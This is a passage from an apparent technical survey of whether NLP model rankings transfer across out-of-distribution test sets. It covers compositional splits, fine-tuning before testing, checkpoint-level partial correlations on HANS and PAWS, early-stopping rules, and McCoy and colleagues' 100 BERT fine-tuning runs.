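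Researchers have split these datasets into training and test parts in several ways. A length split puts the longer examples in the test part, and a template split tests on sentence patterns that are missing from training. A random split has no shift. Sun and colleagues trained six kinds of model on 18 splits. The models were T5, BART (another pretrained model that takes in and produces text), a transformer without pretraining, two LSTMs and a parser designed for compositional tasks.

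| Pairs of splits | Average concurrence |
|---|---|
| A split with itself, trained with different random seeds | 0.76 |
| Two different splits (all 153 pairs) | 0.22 |
| Same dataset, different way of splitting | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same way of splitting | 0.32 |
| Splits of human-written datasets | 0.54 |
| Splits of synthetic datasets | 0.22 |
| One human-written, one synthetic | 0.19 |

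Only ten of the 153 pairs reached a concurrence of 0.7. For length splits, which all four datasets have, concurrence ranged from −0.09 between GeoQuery and SCAN to 0.54 between COGS and GeoQuery. With six models, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.35 by chance alone, so the individual values are imprecise. The overall average is more reliable, although all the pairs share the same six models.

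Splits of one dataset can also rank models very differently. On Spider, BART came last of the six models on the random and length splits but second on the other two. Sun and colleagues conclude that the data used in a test affects the ranking more than the type of generalization the test is meant to measure. For text shifts, this suggests that two test sets may rank models differently even if both are labeled "adversarial" or both are labeled "domain".

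Agreement may look worse in this experiment than it would for a team's shortlist, partly because many models score near zero on SCAN. On its "jump" split, T5 scored 95.0% and none of the other five models got above 0.4%, so the order of those five was due to chance. Sun and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing concurrence with average scores and found no relation. But T5's score raises the average on the jump split to 16%, far enough above zero that their check could easily miss the problem.

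Model rankings also differ between datasets when there is no shift. Tau between the random splits of GeoQuery and Spider, calculated from the published averages, is 0.47, mainly because BART does well on GeoQuery but badly on Spider. Some of the low concurrence therefore comes from how well each model design suits each dataset.

Vocabulary also affects how models compare. The team replaced some words with invented strings but kept the grammar and the task the same. Scores fell sharply for the pretrained models, which no longer benefited from having seen the words before, but not for the others. Concurrence between GeoQuery's random split and its altered versions was 0.54 to 0.69.

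### Training every model for every test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found far better agreement between rankings in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks include MNLI, ANLI, SST-2, Quora Question Pairs, and tests of common sense, mathematics and medicine.

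They first ranked the models as released, with no examples in the input. Then they fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training data, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked them again.

| Kendall's tau between benchmarks | Models as released | After fine-tuning on each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs within language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
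| Pairs within question answering | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Pairs within mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open with each other benchmark | 0.23 | 0.74 |

On average, two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Agreement rose for all but two of the 276 benchmark pairs. A single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after, and this factor rises with pretraining compute.

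The explanation is that the models' earlier training prepared them unequally for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that one model family may seem better than another only because its training included more material resembling the test. T5's training may have included more such material for the GLUE-X paraphrase tasks. Giving every model the same task data removes much of that advantage.

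Zhang and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had produced the agreement by making the models more alike. They ranked the models before any fine-tuning by how well each predicted new text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific papers. For models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the order was largely present in the pretrained models. For instruction-tuned models the average tau was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning improves benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

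This experiment contains no text shift, so its results don't contradict the reversals found under such shifts. Each model is trained on examples from every benchmark it is tested on, which makes all of its scores in-distribution. In the studies of SQuAD or MNLI models, by contrast, patterns that hold only for the training source can help or hurt performance on new text. The size of this effect differs between models and between test sets.

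T5 models fine-tuned on MNLI scored close to chance on ANLI. But when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ANLI's own training data, the rank correlation (tau) between the models' ANLI scores and how well they predicted Wikipedia text rose from 0.40 to 0.73. For MNLI, it rose from 0.35 to 0.76. So models rank in much the usual order on adversarially written text once they have all trained on it.

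Sun and colleagues also trained every model for every dataset, but found little agreement between the rankings. Most of their test sets were built to differ from the matching training set. Their pool has six model designs, while the pool of 61 models runs from Pythia-70M to Qwen2.5-14B, a two-hundredfold range in size. As in other wide pools, that range helps the rankings agree, so the high agreement among the 61 models doesn't guarantee that rankings of a few models of similar size would also agree.

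For the team with six sentiment classifiers, the result helps with the earlier choice of which pretrained model to start from. If the team will have labelled examples from each new source to fine-tune on, a pretrained model that does well after fine-tuning on film reviews will probably also do well after fine-tuning on tweets. If the team already has the six classifiers and has no labelled tweets, it still has to rely on performance under one shift to predict performance under another.

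## Measurements within single fine-tuning runs

Two models in a ranking usually differ in size, pretraining text and training data. Boglioni and colleagues avoid these differences by comparing copies of the same model, called checkpoints, saved during training. They test each checkpoint on the ID set and on seven OOD sets. If HANS and PAWS require the same ability, the checkpoints that do unusually well on HANS should also do unusually well on PAWS. This holds for some models, but for others the checkpoints that do unusually well on HANS tend to do worse on PAWS.

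### From accuracies to partial correlations

The team fine-tuned eight pretrained models: four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters; three models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters from OLMo2, a family trained on openly published data; and SmolLM, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2025. They trained each model with LoRA on 32, 64 or 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, using a template that ends in "Yes or No?". The right answer is "Yes" if the premise entails the hypothesis and "No" otherwise. Unless noted otherwise, the results below come from 128 examples and three runs per model.

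Annotators of different datasets follow different rules for neutral pairs, so the team removed those pairs, and random guessing gets 50% on every set. The seven OOD sets are RTE, WNLI (which asks what a pronoun refers to), SciTail (drawn from science exams), HANS, ANLI, PAWS, and whichever of MNLI and SNLI the model did not train on.

To calculate the partial correlation between two OOD sets, the team first fits a curve for each model and OOD set that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. They use a generalized additive model (GAM), which can capture nonlinear relationships, and exclude the first two checkpoints of each run from the fit because accuracy is very unstable then. They then subtract the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy at every checkpoint and correlate these residuals between the two OOD sets.

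For example, suppose a checkpoint scores 90% on MNLI, and the curves predict 58% on HANS and 60% on PAWS for that score. If it gets 61% and 58%, its residuals are +3 and −2 percentage points. If many of a model's checkpoints have residuals with opposite signs like these, the model has a negative partial correlation between HANS and PAWS. Each residual is the checkpoint's effective robustness, with the model's own training history as the baseline.

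Sun and colleagues correlated rankings across different models, so differences in pretraining affected their results. Here each correlation involves only one pretrained model.

### HANS and PAWS in eight models

The table gives the partial correlation between HANS and PAWS. The third column replaces the flexible curve with a straight line.

| Model | Trained on MNLI, curve | Trained on MNLI, straight line | Trained on SNLI, curve |
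|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.37 | 0.03 | −0.16 |
| OPT 13B | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.10 |
| OPT 30B | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.28 | −0.09 | 0.29 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.59 | −0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo2 32B | −0.49 | −0.31 | −0.32 |

After MNLI training, SmolLM checkpoints that beat expectations on HANS nearly always beat them on PAWS too, whereas OLMo2 32B checkpoints that beat expectations on HANS tend to fall short on PAWS. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the middle OLMo2 model has a clearly positive correlation and the other two have negative ones. Boglioni and colleagues found that models differ in this way for most pairs of test sets, and that average correlations did not rise with model size. They conclude that whether results on two test sets agree depends on the model and its training data as well as on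 the test sets.

In the published values, three of the 21 pairs of test sets have a positive correlation in all eight models after MNLI training: SciTail and PAWS, HANS and ANLI, and ANLI and PAWS. After SNLI training, two other pairs do: MNLI and WNLI, and RTE and HANS. If each sign were a coin toss, all eight would match in only one pair out of 128 on average.

HANS and ANLI come closest to being positively correlated regardless of training set. Their partial correlation averages 0.50 over the 16 combinations of model and training set, and the only negative value is −0.02. Both sets are meant to catch models that rely on shortcuts, so some correlation makes sense. But when the team removes the effect of ID accuracy using straight lines instead of curves, only six of the 16 values are positive, so the result depends on that choice.

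The signs may change because a model's overall leaning towards "Yes" or "No" drifts during training. If a model predicts "Yes" too often on two test sets, a drift towards "No" raises its accuracy on both. If it predicts "Yes" too often on one and "No" too often on the other, the same drift raises its accuracy on the first and lowers it on the second. Separate accuracies for the two answers would show whether this happens, but the study reports only overall accuracy.

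### Is a newer model more consistent?

Boglioni and colleagues report that SmolLM has higher partial correlations on average than OPT 2.7B, a model of similar size released three years earlier. They take this as a sign that newer models generalize more stably.

Averages of the 21 published values only partly support this. After MNLI training, SmolLM averages 0.61 and OPT 2.7B averages 0.02. After SNLI training, SmolLM averages 0.12 and OPT 2.7B averages 0.14. When the runs with 32 and 64 examples are included, SmolLM is clearly ahead in two of the six settings, and the two models differ by no more than about 0.05 in the other four.

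SmolLM's results also change with the training set. All 21 of its correlations are positive after MNLI training, but nine are negative after SNLI training, and each of those nine involves either MNLI or WNLI. One model from each period is too few to show a trend over time.

### Ranking the eight models

The study also gives the accuracy of each model at the checkpoint with the highest ID score, averaged over the three runs. The table shows results on five of the eight test sets for models trained on SNLI.

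| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 94.3 | 78.2 | 68.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| OPT 13B | 95.3 | 82.0 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 48.6 |
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2 7B | 90.6 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 64.6 |
| OLMo2 13B | 80.4 | 61.4 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
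| SmolLM 3B | 97.3 | 90.5 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 76.3 |

Spearman's rho, which we calculated from these scores, is 0.81 between PAWS and HANS, 0.21 between PAWS and MNLI, and −0.57 between PAWS and SciTail. With eight models, chance gives a value beyond 0.74 in either direction about one time in twenty, so only the first of these correlations is clearly different from zero. The pattern is similar after MNLI training, when the ranking on PAWS has a rho of 0.55 with HANS, 0.14 with SNLI and −0.76 with SciTail.

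The negative correlation between PAWS and SciTail comes almost entirely from a difference between OPT and the newer models. Every OPT model beats every newer model on SciTail but loses to all of them on PAWS, where OPT is close to chance. As a result, 16 of the 28 pairs of models rank in opposite orders on the two datasets. Of the 12 pairs within the same group, ten rank in the same order on both.

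The four newer models rank in the order SmolLM, OLMo2 32B, 7B and 13B on MNLI, RTE, SciTail, HANS and PAWS. On WNLI and ANLI, only the top two trade places. Rankings normally agree when models differ this widely in performance, with SNLI scores from 80.4% to 98.0%. Adding four OPT models lowers the agreement because their performance relative to the newer models varies by test set, much as the relative performance of fine-tuned and in-context models does in question answering.

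OPT 30B scores 20 points higher than OLMo2 7B on SciTail but 15 points lower on PAWS. OPT also scores higher on SNLI, the in-distribution test, so a team that chose between the two models by either SciTail or SNLI accuracy would pick the one that does worse on PAWS.

The newer models may lead on PAWS because they saw it, or material like it, during pretraining after OPT came out in 2022. Boglioni and colleagues ran two tests for such contamination, and most results were inconclusive. They argue that the models have not simply memorized the test sets, because their scores would then be much higher. Partial exposure could still have raised the newer models' PAWS scores, but it would not explain why OPT leads on SciTail.

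### One model's checkpoints and different models can give opposite answers

SciTail and PAWS show that a correlation within one run doesn't establish that model rankings transfer. After MNLI training, the partial correlation between the two sets is positive in all eight models, ranging from 0.46 to 0.93, and it stays positive in all eight with straight-line fits. Yet models that rank higher on SciTail tend to rank lower on PAWS (rho = −0.76), and controlling for the ID ranking changes rho only to −0.80.

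Both results can be true. For example, during training OPT 30B might go from 72% to 76% on SciTail and from 47% to 50% on PAWS, while OLMo2 32B goes from 52% to 55% on SciTail and from 65% to 68% on PAWS. Each model improves on both sets together, which could give a positive correlation within each run. But OPT stays ahead on SciTail and behind on PAWS throughout. This gap comes from the models' pretraining, which is the same for all checkpoints of a run and so doesn't affect the correlation within it.

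The reverse also happens after SNLI training, where HANS and PAWS rank the eight models in a similar order but their partial correlations within runs average only 0.11. One test set may therefore still be useful for choosing between models on another, even when correlations within runs are low. Low correlations mean only that small changes in a checkpoint's performance on one set do little to predict changes on the other.

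### How far to trust the correlations

Checkpoints' OOD accuracy fluctuates only slightly around the fitted curve, differing from it by 1.4 percentage points on average.

Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so they don't count as separate observations. Boglioni and colleagues do not state how many checkpoints they saved. Suppose there were 60 per model, and that residuals at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation φ of 0.9. For two unrelated series of this kind, the effective number of observations is approximately

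60 × (1 − φ²) / (1 + φ²) = 6.3.

The partial correlation would then have a standard deviation of about 0.4 by chance alone, compared with 0.13 for 60 independent observations. Two unrelated test sets would have a partial correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in five. If this is roughly right, many of the sign changes between models could be noise, and so could some of the agreement.

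Slow drift can even produce correlations near 1 or −1. If a model's ID accuracy levels off at 97% while its HANS accuracy keeps rising and its PAWS accuracy keeps falling, the curve can predict only one value for each set at 97%. The residuals then rise steadily on HANS and fall on PAWS, so their correlation is close to −1, even though the model has changed direction only once. Something like this may explain the correlation of −0.99 between RTE and PAWS for OLMo2 7B.

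Some of the models barely learned the task. OLMo2 13B reached 61.2% on MNLI after training on it, and its seven OOD scores lie between 50.9% and 57.0%. Correlating small changes in near-chance scores reveals little about generalization. OLMo2 32B averaged 87.4% on MNLI over three runs, but the standard deviation was 12 points on MNLI and 24.8 points on SNLI. Two runs at about 96% on SNLI and one at 53% would produce the SNLI deviation, so one run probably failed.

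Both negative correlations for HANS and PAWS after MNLI training come from the three OLMo2 models. The four OPT models and SmolLM all have positive ones. Part of the instability may therefore come from runs that went badly, but not all of it can, because OLMo2 32B still has a negative correlation after SNLI training, where all its runs reached about 98%.

The results also depend on the choice of curve. On average, flexible curves account for 62% of the variation in OOD accuracy and straight lines for 45%. The flexible curves are the better choice because straight lines leave a trend in the residuals. Even so, a result for OLMo2 13B flips from 0.59 to −0.89 between the two methods, which makes it hard to rely on. Boglioni and colleagues wrote in a preprint that the choice had only a minor impact, but they say in the published version that it matters.

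The flexible curves fit some test sets poorly. For OLMo2 32B trained on 32 SNLI examples, their average error is four accuracy points on MNLI and less than one on each of the other sets. Partial correlations tend to be higher where the curves fit better (correlation 0.4). Boglioni and colleagues note that better curves might therefore raise the partial correlations, but they draw no firm conclusion because the measure of fit also depends on how much accuracy varies.

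These results all come from natural language inference models trained on very little data. Tu and colleagues counted 727 MNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, and a random sample of 128 pairs would include at least one of them only about a fifth of the time. These models therefore had little chance to learn from such pairs, unlike models trained on all of MNLI. The correlation between scores on HANS and on other test sets could differ for fully trained models, and nobody has yet run the same analysis on question answering, sentiment or toxicity.

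### Choosing when to stop training

Correlations within a run are directly relevant to choosing which checkpoint of a model to keep. Mosbach and colleagues, whose training setup Boglioni and colleagues followed, compared three rules for OPT models fine-tuned on 16 examples: keeping the checkpoint with the best ID score, the last checkpoint, or the one with the best score on HANS.

Only the largest models did well on HANS with the ID rule, but smaller ones could too with the HANS rule. For instance, seven of ten runs of the 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on RTE did at least as well on HANS as on RTE. The last checkpoint often did well on HANS after training on RTE but usually did poorly after training on MNLI. The stopping rule alone can therefore change how model sizes compare on HANS.

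The HANS rule needs labelled HANS examples, though perhaps not many. For OPT 13B trained on 128 MNLI examples, Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 random examples were enough to estimate OOD performance. A score from 50 examples has a standard error of up to seven points, so it can distinguish a good checkpoint from one at chance but not from another good one.

Whether a checkpoint chosen on HANS is also better on PAWS depends on the model. Suppose a team picks the checkpoint with the best HANS score from 20 with equal MNLI accuracy, and that residuals are roughly normal and of the average size that Boglioni and colleagues found. The chosen checkpoint would be about three points above average on HANS. On PAWS, it would be almost three points above average with SmolLM's correlation of 0.84, but one and a half points below with OLMo2 32B's correlation of −0.49. These effects are small compared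 with the difference that the choice of model can make, since SmolLM beats OPT 30B on PAWS by 27 points after SNLI training.

Stopping by ID score can also miss the best checkpoint in toxicity detection. Teney and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-tiny on Civil Comments with five training methods and ten random seeds each, and measured accuracy after every epoch. Each comment is labeled toxic or non-toxic and may mention a group, such as Christians or men. Some of these mentions coincidentally go together with the toxic label in the training data, so the team also measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of label and group.

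In-distribution (ID) accuracy and worst-group accuracy usually rose and then fell, but they peaked at different epochs. Choosing the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy would therefore usually sacrifice some worst-group accuracy. Noise could explain part of this, because two noisy curves seldom peak at exactly the same epoch, and worst-group accuracy is measured on only a fraction of the test set. However, with BERT-tiny frozen and only a classifier trained on top, the best checkpoint by one score was nearly the best by the other. The conflict seems to arise mainly when training changes the whole network.

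The same paper reports a clearer conflict between ID and OOD accuracy under a real text shift. BERT-tiny learned to sort abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects, and the OOD test used papers from a different period. Epochs with higher ID accuracy often had lower OOD accuracy, and the same was true across training methods.

Teney and colleagues recommend analysing epochs separately for each model because pooling models can hide such conflicts. Each of these two text experiments has only one OOD score, so they can show that the ID score is a poor stopping rule, but not whether scores on two OOD sets would peak at the same epoch.

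### A hundred runs of one model

Fine-tuning the same model twice also gives two different candidates, even when the team changes nothing on purpose. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the test examples, and all 100 labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly. With this much overlap, a gap of up to about half a percentage point between two runs could be due to the choice of test examples, so differences in the runs' MNLI rankings are mostly noise.

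On HANS, the runs differed far more. The dataset has six main categories, one for each combination of three shortcuts and two correct answers. Accuracy was fairly stable on five of them but ranged from 5% to 55% on the sixth, the word-overlap pairs without entailment. Within that category, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On one of the thirty kinds of sentence in HANS, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

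These differences are too large to be explained by sampling error. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that nothing in the network's design favours the ones that track word order.

This variation also limits what we can learn from comparing two architectures. If the scores are close to normal, a range of 50 points over 100 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly ten points. Two teams that each averaged three runs of the same BERT would then typically differ by about eight points on this category. The average over all of HANS varies less because this category makes up only a sixth of it, so the full 50-point range moves that average by about eight points. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiment, BERT-base gained 15 points under different training code, which is nearly twice that, so random variation in this category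 cannot explain the whole gain.

These 100 models are as similar as a team's own candidate runs could be, so differences in ID accuracy could not make two OOD rankings agree. McCoy and colleagues tested only HANS, so their results don't show whether the runs that handle word order best would also do best on PAWS, ANLI or a new source of text. They published the weights of all 100 models, so another team could test this without training anything.
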